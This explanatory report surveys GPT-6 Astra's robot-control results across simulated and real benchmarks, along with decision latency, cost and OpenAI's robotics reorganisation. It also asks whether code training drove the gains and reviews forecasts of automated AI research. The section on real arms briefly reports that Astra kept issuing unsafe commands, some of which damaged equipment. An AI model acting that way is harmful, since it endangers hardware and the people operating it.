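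The comparison slightly favoured Astra, because the researchers gave it a written description of each task and its scoring, which the specialist models didn't have. Williams wrote on 1 October that Astra had been top only "briefly".

The score also depends heavily on the test conditions. SenseTime and its partners ran Astra with different software around the model and measured 15.6%, which is below DM0.5's result. Astra's success rate reached 81.9% when it had notes and programs it had prepared from demonstrations and could make up to ten times the usual number of movements. Astra often detects a failed grasp and tries again, so a higher limit lets it finish tasks that the normal limit would cut off. These attempts averaged more than three hours each, and the simulation paused whenever Astra was thinking.

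In 340 matched trials, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* found that showing Astra one recorded demonstration lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%, and describing the demonstration in words lowered it to 12.9%. The researchers suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the demonstration, where the objects were in different places.

Astra was better at learning from its own mistakes. The researchers tested this in eight scenes where it could already pick up the requested object. It still succeeded in all eight when they turned the camera images upside down, and in four when they reversed the directions of its commands. In one of those four, Astra wrote a note that it had confused forward and back. A fixed program could not have made that correction, but eight scenes are too few to measure how well Astra adapts.

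### Nvidia's comparison in simulation

In October, Nvidia's researchers reported a larger lead on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks for a robot arm. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) lists the study as *Astranomy*, by Yang, Khetan and Zhang. An agent running Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for specialised models (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). The agent used Codex; without it, Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time, still 15 points ahead (宋, 2026, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*).

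Other teams confirmed the lead but measured lower scores. SenseTime's report gives Astra 57.1% on RoboLab with the standard number of movements and 69.2% with up to ten times as many, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. *Embo-Harness* tried 20 of the tasks three times each. Astra succeeded 40.0% of the time when it specified the gripper's movement frame by frame, and 20.0% when it set the joint angles. The same model could therefore look much better or much worse than a good specialist, depending on the software around it.

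RoboLab has no training set, so models are tested without training on its tasks. This is a sensible way to test how a robot handles unfamiliar jobs, but specialised models are weakest under these conditions. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) notes that they usually need extra training for each new task. An engineer installing a robot in a factory would normally provide that training.

### Real arms and real objects

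Within days of Astra's release, the evaluation company Robocurve connected it to two physical robot arms. Huxiu reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 8. On the next task, fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot, Astra succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts. It often found the piece, gripped the knob and carried it to the slot, but could not push it in.

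SenseTime and its partners found the same pattern on eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid, without demonstrations. The table combines their results with Robocurve's.

| Task on real hardware | Successful attempts by Astra |
|---|---|
| Putting a block in a bowl | 19 of 20 |
| Moving rigid objects on a table | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth | 2 of 4 |
| Driving around to find something | 9 of 23 |
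| Fitting a round puzzle piece | 2 of 20 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

Extra attempts solve the problem less easily on real robots than in simulation. When a gripper presses too hard on the table, the arm's safety system stops it and usually ends the trial. Repeated grasping heated the motors of one robot hand to 62°C, and an overheated torso ended both of a wheeled robot's attempts to collect flowers. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* abandoned its official test on real robots because Astra kept giving unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt.

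People also did some of the preparation. With one pair of five-fingered hands, Astra failed to grasp a toy in three attempts. After someone wrote scripts for closing the fingers, it succeeded in all three further attempts. The robots needed no new training, but an expert had to work out how to use the hand.

The most useful evidence of progress on real hardware comes from Ember-0, the robotics company XDOF's test of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, some of which involve tools, memory or soft objects. XDOF repeats each task 30 times on six robot stations, and people label the missed grasps and collisions. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% about two months later.

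The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, picked up bread with tongs in 90% of attempts, up from 10%. It was also the first to tie a knot in a rope and to unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 valid attempts. Cloth and rope change shape whenever the robot pulls on them, so the model has to keep locating the corners and loops. It did this using only cameras, because the robots had no touch sensors.

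Ember-0's two averages compare a general-purpose model with its successor, so they are better evidence of the pace of improvement than of any lead over specialists. XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models soon. The successor also reached first place within a day on RoboColosseum, which ranks models head-to-head on an inexpensive real robot arm.

### A humanoid that can play the piano but not load a dishwasher

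In October, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a preview of tests with physical robot arms. In November it published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which tested models on a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1. Each model controlled the robot through a coding agent's harness. The model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then scored on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts, for a total of 100 attempts.

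| Model | Score out of 100, with partial credit | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 of 100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 of 100 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. Every model easily walked the robot to its goal. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

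These results fit RoboDojo's in one respect, because working out a tune or a sum is a large part of the piano and abacus tasks. The conveyor result is harder to explain that way, but practice may account for it, since a model that had learned to fit the part could save the method as code and reuse it. The test ranks only language models, so it can't show whether a VLA model would load the dishwasher any better.

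### Seconds per decision

Nvidia found that Astra averaged 18.56 seconds per decision when it chose the movements directly, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). The legged robots in Anthropic's tests, which take a command every 12 milliseconds, would need about 1,500 in that time.

One experimenter had Astra set the joint positions of a simulated four-legged robot 50 times per simulated second, pausing the simulation for each decision. Huxiu reports that 250 decisions produced about five seconds of walking. Computing those decisions would take more than an hour at the speed Nvidia measured.

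Slow decisions cause trouble even for a robot that can safely stand still, because the room around it keeps changing. SenseTime's team built a simulated apartment in which time keeps passing while the model thinks, and had Astra cook an egg. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but each decision took several seconds, and it turned the burner off about 90 seconds too late, after the egg had charred. In another trial, Astra opened the refrigerator to put away milk and left the door open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table.

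Waiting for the model can also make a short job take very long. RoboDojo normally allows 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but SenseTime's team found that an attempt took an average of 55 minutes of computing. On a real G1, waiting for Astra took up about 90% of the time, and one attempt to pick something up and drop it took over an hour. 数智前线 gives the example of a BMW production line that loads a part every 37 seconds, which would give Astra time for one decision, or perhaps two.

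According to 量子位, the average delay on XDOF's robots fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra. This matters to someone waiting for a robot to clear a table, but the delay would have to fall by a further factor of more than 800 to keep a robot balanced.

A large model can be faster than this, though. *ScaleVLA* (2026) connects a general vision-language model with 552 billion parameters to a smaller network trained to produce robot movements. The system skips the written reasoning and produces a batch of movements in a median of 216 milliseconds. On a real two-armed robot, it plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 4 of 10 for a version built on a model with 2 billion parameters. Astra failed all 11 of its plug trials, which suggests that robot training is still useful for this kind of work, though the robots and plugs were different.

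ScaleVLA is a specialised robot model that consists mostly of a general-purpose model, and using a larger general-purpose model made it better at a precise job. Specialised models could therefore keep their lead in speed and precision while depending more and more on the companies that build general models.

### What an attempt costs

Most of these tests involve repeatedly sending images to a very large model. Toropov paid about $5 per attempt for Astra to sort objects on a real robot. In Nvidia's tests, having Astra review a VLA model's movements cost $17.72 per attempt, according to 数智前线. 数智前线 also cites a case from SenseTime's report in which putting a pen in a holder took more than four hours and cost $55.

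*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports that Astra used 1.132 billion tokens of text and images in 50 RoboDojo attempts under direct control, or about 23 million per attempt. With help from π0.5, it used 625 million. SenseTime's team estimates the price at about $1 per million tokens, since most of the tokens repeat earlier input and cost less. At that price, direct control costs about $23 per attempt, and using π0.5 as well costs about $12.

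A laboratory can afford this, and so can a company that needs a difficult job done once, but it is much too expensive for a robot that repeats a short movement all day. The price of running AI models may fall quickly, but the comparison with models built for robots will still depend on how many times a general-purpose model must run before the robot moves.

Astra also runs on remote computers, because it is far too large for a robot to carry. Williams notes that a robot would probably still need a small model on board in case the connection failed. O'Shei adds that sending images to a data centre and waiting for a reply takes time and network capacity, and argues that factories can't accept safety controls that depend on a connection. A remote model could still make the plan while local software handles stopping and balance.

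### OpenAI disbands its robotics team

On 13 November 2026, Fortune revealed that OpenAI had disbanded its separate robotics team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the researchers moved to the company's main research group under Mark Chen, while the hardware and applied teams joined a larger division under Greg Brockman. The change was so recent that OpenAI still had a booth reserved at a robotics conference in Austin that week, though the booth was empty.

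The company presented this as a way to speed up its robotics work. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora, which have to learn something about how the physical world behaves. General-purpose models, including Astra, then turned out to be able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem" and expects general intelligence to handle it much as it handles legal or financial work.

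Disbanding the robotics team was a sharp change of direction for OpenAI. The company had closed its first robotics team in 2020 for lack of data and formed another in 2024. By early 2026 it had about 100 people collecting robot data in San Francisco and was planning a second laboratory, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). By 宋's count, OpenAI disbanded the team 166 days after publicly launching it as OpenAI Robotics.

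Money is another possible reason. Shao reports that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations in the latest quarter, was preparing for a possible stock market listing, and had already dropped Sora to focus on its main products. A company in that position might merge a small team into a larger one even if it had doubts about general models.

But OpenAI still plans to show a humanoid robot in 2027, and one of its engineers, David Schnurr, said that robotics research was continuing and that 15 related jobs were open, according to 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*. The reorganisation is good evidence that OpenAI expects progress to come from general models. It is weaker evidence that these models can do without robot data, because the researchers who know how to use that data now work on the general models.

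### What roboticists expect

Reactions to Astra varied widely, as 数智前线 reports. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, and predicted that GPT-7 might solve robot intelligence outright in 2027. Zhu Zheng, who co-founded a company that builds models of the physical world, said that language-model companies might absorb the business of companies like his in one or two years. Wang's company is best known for its hardware, so it would gain from a capable model that any robot could use. Zhu's warning is more persuasive because he was predicting trouble for his own industry.

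Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, disagreed, because Astra is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Haoxiang You of Yale described Astra as "not very useful" for now but said its abilities had shocked people.

Some founders of robotics companies had similar reservations. Chen Boyuan found that Astra could take 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup, and concluded that physical AI needs its own foundation model. Jia Peng accepted that Astra understands space and unfamiliar surroundings, but did not expect such a model to do productive work for another three to five years. He wanted the equivalent of Claude Code, a tool that people would use because it got the job done.

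In an informal survey of more than 100 people at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh around the start of October, only about a third said that robotics research was over, according to an investor quoted by 数智前线. The largest group regarded large models as a tool for their own work.

Touch was one of the areas where models built for robots seemed least likely to be overtaken. Rodney Brooks had argued that robots would lack dexterity until they could feel what they were holding. Researchers at Tsinghua University gave Astra a few demonstrations and converted the signals from touch sensors on a gripper into images. 数智前线 reported that Astra's average success rate on one benchmark rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8%, and that its success rate at pulling out a stuck key rose from 30% to 90%. The results support Brooks's view that touch matters. They also suggest that a general-purpose model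 can use a new sense without robot training if someone builds the sensor.

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, makes a case for specialised companies that doesn't depend on Astra's present weaknesses. According to O'Shei's summary of the Fortune article, he says that companies with robots on factory floors collect data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce. RoboDojo's results give this some support, since the best specialists were strongest where they had demonstrations to learn from.

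General-purpose models can use that kind of data too, however. On SIMPLE, a simulated humanoid benchmark, SenseTime's team found that studying demonstrations raised Astra's success rate on four tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%, with no change to the model. The benefit was smaller when test tasks differed from the recorded ones, so a factory's own recordings would remain valuable, but the factory might give them to a general-purpose model instead of training a specialised one.

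## Was coding the cause of the gains in robotics?

GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessors at computer use, vision and mathematics as well as at controlling robots, so its robot results alone can't show why it improved. At least six explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training on code | Of two models alike in size and vision, the one trained on more code controls robots better, even when it writes no program |
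| Overall scale | Larger models, and models with higher general scores, do better on every robot and interface |
| Better vision and 3D understanding | Gains are largest where the model must judge positions from images |
| Training to operate computer screens | Direct control improves along with clicking and dragging, whether or not programming improves |
| Better learning from failed attempts | First attempts stay about as bad, while later ones improve |
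| Undisclosed robot data | Results are best on common robots and drop sharply when the cameras or controls change |

### Code models and text models as household planners

The best test of the first prediction comes from *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), in which Huang, Abbeel and colleagues had code models and text models plan 88 household tasks, such as making breakfast. In other tests of the time, Codex had an advantage mainly when the problem looked like a program, but here the models read and wrote only ordinary English, with steps like "walk to living room". Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task, and the researchers measured how often the plans could run in a simulated home.

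| Model | Parameters | Judged correct | Could run in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 63.1% | 17.6% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 65.3% | 29.9% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 64.9% | 18.1% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 49.4% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3, trained further on household plans | 13 billion | 64.9% | 66.1% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 77.9% | 7.8% |

The 12-billion-parameter Codex and the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 are nearly a matched pair, since Codex was a version of GPT-3 with further training on code. Codex's share of correct plans was 15 percentage points higher. This is the most direct evidence that training on code helps with anything resembling robotics, but it is weak. The judges disagreed enough that the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The smaller Codex had no advantage over GPT-Neo, although GPT-Neo's training data also contained some code.

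Two other rows support rival explanations. The largest text model wrote the best plans, and training on household plans raised the medium-sized GPT-3 to the same level as Codex. The last column is harder to interpret, because the smaller models often copied the example they had been shown, which gave them a plan that would run. Huang and colleagues also assumed that other software would carry out steps such as "grab cup", so the test covers only planning.

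The code-as-policy papers of the same year scored programs instead. Liang and colleagues gave four OpenAI models 37 robot-themed programming problems, such as finding the closest point in a set, and scored the answers with automatic tests, without a robot. The smaller text model solved 3% and the smaller Codex model 54%, while the larger text model solved 68% and the larger Codex model 81%. Code training clearly helped, but so did size, although OpenAI never disclosed how large the Codex models were. OpenAI had also trained the larger text model to follow instructions. When the researchers let the models split each program into smaller functions and write those separately, the larger text model solved 84%, more than the larger Codex model had without this help.

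In the simulated home that Singh and colleagues used, Codex outscored GPT-3 by six points. Removing the explanatory comments and the checks from GPT-3's prompts lowered its score by 16 points, so those parts of the prompt mattered more than the choice between the two models. *Robotic Programmer* (2025) later found that a stronger code-writing base model improved a robot system that runs on generated programs. This result fits the programming claim, but it doesn't show that code training helps a model that chooses the robot's movements itself.

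### Do general scores predict success with a robot?

If overall ability were the cause, a model's scores on ordinary tests should predict how well it controls a robot. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine open models that read images and text. They turned each one into a VLA model in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters and training the whole network on the same robot demonstrations. They then ran the resulting policies in three simulators. The table shows four of the nine models. The Calvin column gives the average number of tasks completed in a sequence of five.

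| Base model | Parameters | Calvin | SimplerEnv | LIBERO, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, small | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, medium | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 billion | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

General scores predicted success on Calvin, where the Qwen models led, but not on the other two benchmarks. KosMos-2, the smallest of the nine models, was the worst on Calvin and the best on SimplerEnv. Pretraining still mattered a great deal, because policies trained from scratch performed very poorly on both. A model seems to need some general knowledge of images and language, but beyond that point, higher general scores don't reliably predict robot skill.

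Extra training in spatial reasoning didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen models to point at locations, estimate distances and answer questions about robot recordings. The models improved on those tasks, in one case by 60%, but none produced a better policy on Calvin than the original model did. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) reports somewhat better results from such training, which helped a robot model follow instructions but was not enough to teach it to move.

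The weak point was the part of the network that processes images. When the researchers kept it fixed during robot training, PaliGemma's Calvin score fell from 3.51 to 0.50. In another experiment, they first taught a Qwen model to predict robot actions from real photographs, then trained it as a policy with the vision part fixed. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% if the vision part could change in the first stage, but only to 28.0% if the language part alone could change. Code is text, so training on it would be unlikely to fix this weakness.

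However, none of these experiments varied the amount of code, and the models were far smaller than Astra. SimplerEnv has only 96 trials per model, so a gap of a few points there is weak evidence. The policies also learned from robot demonstrations, whereas Astra had to rely on its existing knowledge, so general ability may matter more for a model like Astra.

### Clues from the strengths and weaknesses of newer models

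Ilie and colleagues attribute Claude's progress with the robot dog to general scaling. That is evidence against a hidden robotics programme at Anthropic, but coding could still have caused the gains, since scaling up a Claude model presumably means more training on code along with more of everything else.

A simple version of the scaling explanation also predicts even progress, and progress has been uneven. On a combined score for most of Anthropic's robot tests, Claude rose from 0.115 with Opus 4 to 0.389 with Mythos Preview. But Berman and colleagues found the most consistent gains when other software handled the details of movement, and some newer models were no better than their predecessors at direct control. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, success at correcting an incomplete turn rose by 24 points, while success at getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%.

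The same tests provide the best evidence that coding was not the main cause of progress in direct control. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote controllers for the four-legged robot that were about as good as Claude's, but they did far worse than Claude when they had to set the motor forces themselves, so good programming was evidently not enough for good direct control.

Better vision fits the results more closely. Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they could not get enough detail from the images. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with them, so by then the models were getting something from the images that the descriptions left out. Since extra reasoning time had barely helped most models, the researchers concluded that the improvement between generations came from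 other skills, "like better vision, numerical consistency, or 3D understanding".

Astra's release gave this explanation a rough test. OpenAI's demonstrations included 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, and Williams reports that this jump in spatial reasoning led people to ask whether Astra would be good at robotics. The following week, an OpenAI robotics employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the fifth attempt was strikingly good. People had guessed correctly from its spatial skill, but both abilities appeared in the same model, so some other change could have produced both.

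Training for computer use is one possible cause of the gains, and OpenAI presented the circuit board and the transmission as examples of computer use. Operating a screen is a lot like operating an arm directly, because in both cases the model looks at an image, picks a point, acts and looks again. If this practice were enough, the best computer-use models should all be good with robots, but they may not be. Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as Astra on OSWorld 2.0, while Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model of the same period, was much worse than Astra at putting a block in a bowl. This is only a hint, because nobody ran both tests on the same Claude model.

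Coding scores don't establish whether coding caused the gains in robotics, because either side could pick a test that supports its view. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, success at adding features to software rose by less than two points, while success on long command-line jobs rose by more than 20.

Learning from failure explains part of the progress on simple control problems, where newer Claude models gained mostly on later attempts. Mythos Preview was a partial exception, since many of its first attempts at balancing a pendulum were already sound. Berman and colleagues tested how far back this learning reached by deleting most of the record of each robot arm trial, leaving only the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. The models apparently reacted to the last few movements and built up little understanding of the task over the trial.

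Practice at debugging could have taught them to react this way, as the coding companies expected, but so could any training in which an agent sees the results of its actions. Astra may also learn from watching. According to Huxiu, a Carnegie Mellon researcher gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and Astra did the task with a robot arm on the first try. But that was a single demonstration, and recorded examples made Astra perform worse in larger tests on RoboDojo.

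### Could the models have trained on robot data?

Astra has no publicly known robot training, but it may have had some that was not disclosed. OpenAI had about 100 people collecting robot data by early 2026. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the customers of a startup selling first-person videos of physical work include three frontier AI labs. According to Huxiu, OpenAI was advertising 27 robotics jobs by 19 September, up from 11 in May, including jobs collecting data from a large group of robots in constant use. None of this shows what data Astra was trained on, because a company can hire robotics staff and buy videos for a separate robot model.

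Experiments with smaller models gave mixed results on how much such data would help. In *CHAMP* (2026), a humanoid's success rate across seven simulated tasks was 84.8% when its model had first trained on human body and hand movements, and 71.9% when it had not. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) found no such benefit for an arm moving chess pieces. After training on 10,000 demonstrations of the task, a general vision-language model succeeded 60% of the time, the same as π0.5, which had already trained on robot data. The researchers made this comparison only with their largest set of demonstrations, and earlier robot training may matter more when there are fewer.

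Astra's behaviour gives some reason to doubt that it depends on memorised robot recordings. It could still pick up the right object with its camera images upside down, and sometimes with its commands reversed. A model that had simply learned which movement goes with which picture should have failed nearly all of those trials. The trials don't rule out a smaller contribution, for example from videos of hands at work that improved Astra's general grasp of space. OpenAI says its researchers began the year expecting video models to be the way into robotics, which also suggests that they did not train Astra mainly for robots.

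### An experiment that would decide the matter

Training on code probably explains much of the gain when a robot runs a program that the model wrote. When the model controls the robot directly, better vision and 3D understanding have more support as explanations. All of this evidence comes from models that differ in many ways, and a company with enough computing power could run much better tests.

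To test whether coding caused the gains, researchers would train several copies of a model from scratch, all the same size and with the same images and videos. Some would have code in their training data, and others would have the same amount of carefully chosen text instead. A further group would train on all the text plus the code, and would be compared with text-only models trained for equally long. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen used the same method with small text models. Researchers would also have to remove screenshots of programs, or the models meant to train without code would learn from them.

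A model that had never seen code could not write a program, so each model would then get the same short practice with two interfaces. It would write programs using low-level primitives in one and choose each gripper position itself in the other. Trials with both interfaces would use the same robot, scenes and number of retries, and the researchers would score first attempts separately. They would also repeat some trials with exact object positions supplied, to measure how much of any difference came from vision.

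| Effect of code on written programs | Effect of code on direct control | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Better | None | Code helps a model to program robots, and the training claim fails for robot movement |
| Better | Better | Training on code transfers to physical control |
| Better | Worse | Code displaces something that direct control needs |
| None | None | Other changes caused the gains |

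The main obstacle is that small models would fail almost every task, whether or not they were trained on code. Even GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of its attempts on RoboDojo. To get around this, the researchers could give partial credit for reaching and grasping an object, or turn every model into a VLA model as Zhang and colleagues did. They would also need about 1,100 attempts per model to reliably detect a rise in success rate from 20% to 25%, and several separately trained copies of each model to account for chance differences.

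Pretraining even one pair of models, each the size of the larger Olmo 3 model, would occupy about a thousand chips for three months. With less compute, researchers could take a finished open model that can read images and give one copy reinforcement learning on coding tasks and a second copy the same amount on office tasks. The second copy would help separate the effect of coding from the effect of practice at long jobs. Researchers would test both copies on a robot before and after the training. This would test the kind of training that coding companies now rely on, but it wouldn't show the effect of code in pretraining.

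## Why were coding agents expected to automate machine-learning research?

The research claim does not depend on how such an experiment would turn out, because it does not require coding to teach a model anything about the physical world. The argument goes like this:

1. Researchers in machine learning do much of their work by writing and running code.
2. Their experiments return scores, such as a model's error rate, so an agent can find out whether a change helped.
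3. Agents that write and run experiments therefore increase the amount of research a company can do.
4. That research produces better models, which write better experiments, and the cycle repeats.
5. The models that come out of this cycle solve robotics and whatever other problems remain.

People disagree mostly about how much faster research would go if coding took almost no time, and about whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder to find.

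### From Good's machine to the automated researcher

The idea of machines that design better machines is much older than coding agents. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces it through Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described the mechanism in 1959. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, and what he named an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

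Good's machine had to be better than people at everything before the explosion could begin. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI only has to automate AI research, a job people already do entirely on computers. Researchers read papers, think of questions, write experiments, interpret the results and start again. He adds that some of the field's biggest advances were very simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output.

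He expected companies to have enough chips by 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. Tens of millions of chips would generate about a trillion tokens an hour, and he assumed that a person thinks at about 6,000 tokens an hour. That would equal nearly 200 million researchers, but he set aside half the chips for experiments.

He estimated that better algorithms were already cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, or 100,000-fold over a decade. He thought automated researchers could make a decade of that progress in a year. In his forecast, research would move at 1.5 to 2 times its old pace in 2026–27, at least three times in 2027–28, when AI could do more than 90% of the work, and at least ten times in 2028–29.

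### A superhuman coder, then a superhuman researcher

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned the argument into a detailed scenario in which coding is automated first. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) supplied numbers for that scenario. With its "superhuman coder", a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every human researcher, each finishing the coding involved in research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman researcher would do the same for all research work, including deciding which experiments to run.

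They expected coding to come first because it has more training data and is easier to check. The table gives their median forecasts, which assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training stops growing.

| Stage | Forecast date | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
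| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| AI researcher far beyond any human | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence in every field | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

These dates are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and they later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario's creators considered 2027 the most likely single year, but it was not a consensus date, and Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out.

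### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

Suppose coding takes a share *p* of research time, and agents make it *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a 100-day project includes 40 days of coding, agents that code ten times as fast would cut the coding to 4 days but leave the other 60 days of work unchanged. The project would take 64 days, so research would go about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave those 60 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.67 times.

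| Share of time spent coding | Coding 10 times faster | Coding 100 times faster | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5.00 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 16.81 | 20.00 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this reasoning. They assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next. By the formula, even a fivefold gain would require coding to take up 81% of research time.

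They reach five differently, by arguing that teams would change how they work. A company usually divides its chips among several projects, partly because each team needs time to write code between experiments. If the code were ready almost immediately, the company could give all its chips to the most valuable project, which they estimate would speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. They add lesser gains from running smaller experiments, catching bugs before a run, and testing more variables at once, then subtract a little because copies of one model would share blind spots. The formula doesn't rule out a fivefold speedup achieved this way, because it assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but the gains are guesses.

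METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies the same formula to all the tasks in AI research. It assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of them in January 2026. If AI does its share almost instantly, people's effective labour rises by a factor of 1.33 to 2.

When AI automates research tasks, research output rises by less than effective labour, because output also depends on chips. In METR's model, output is proportional to the product of labour and compute, each raised to its own exponent. A typical exponent for labour is about 0.25. If AI did 99% of the tasks, effective labour would be 100 times greater, but with the same chips, output would be only 100^0.25, or about 3.2, times greater.

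Even so, the model's median date for 99% automation is 2032, and in most of its simulations research output is at least 300 times greater by 2035. Growing computing power accounts for much of that increase. The forecast doesn't require AI to automate every task or to have better judgement than the best human researchers, so rapid progress is possible even without the sudden takeoff in *AI 2027*.

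### Would agents run out of computing power?

Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power the most important bottleneck. A company with a million times as many researchers would have no more chips for experiments, so the researchers might spend most of their time waiting. He credits James Bradbury with the most compelling version of this objection. Universities employ tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, yet they contribute relatively little to progress at the leading companies, which Bradbury attributes to a lack of chips.

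Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other problems and didn't know the companies' methods. He also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI, although it did not seem to be progressing much faster. Agents could also use chips more carefully than people do, by testing ideas on small models, checking every line of code before a run and stopping unpromising experiments early. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would reduce the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10.

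These are informal estimates, but they make a large initial gain plausible. They are weaker evidence for continued acceleration, because a company can eliminate a wasteful habit only once. After that, it needs new ideas that make each experiment more informative or each chip more productive.

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to measure the computing bottleneck with surveys. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more chips. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the usual computing power for each hour of work, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this would reduce productivity per hour to 22% of normal. Multiplying 30 by 0.22 gives a speed-up of about seven times.

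They got from 7 to roughly 25 by adding the benefits of having more researchers and making them all as good as the best human. When they instead estimated each source of improvement separately, as they had for the superhuman coder, they got 417, which they rejected as too high. They acknowledge that this is a reason to be wary of the fivefold estimate for the coder as well.

### Knowing what to try

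An agent that quickly carries out bad ideas will mostly waste computing power. Forecasters call the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them "research taste", and a survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland suggests that it matters a great deal. They asked eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to imagine two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best researcher and one where everyone was only as good as the median researcher. The median answer was that the first would make progress 6.25 times as fast as the second. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 of that speedup to better choice of experiments.

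Aschenbrenner expects models to acquire this judgement through practice. He describes an intern at a leading AI company who kept suggesting experiments, and a senior researcher who replied that he could already predict the results. The researcher had learned to do this from years of experiments. A model could study the records of every experiment the company had run, and developers could train it to predict the outcomes of millions more.

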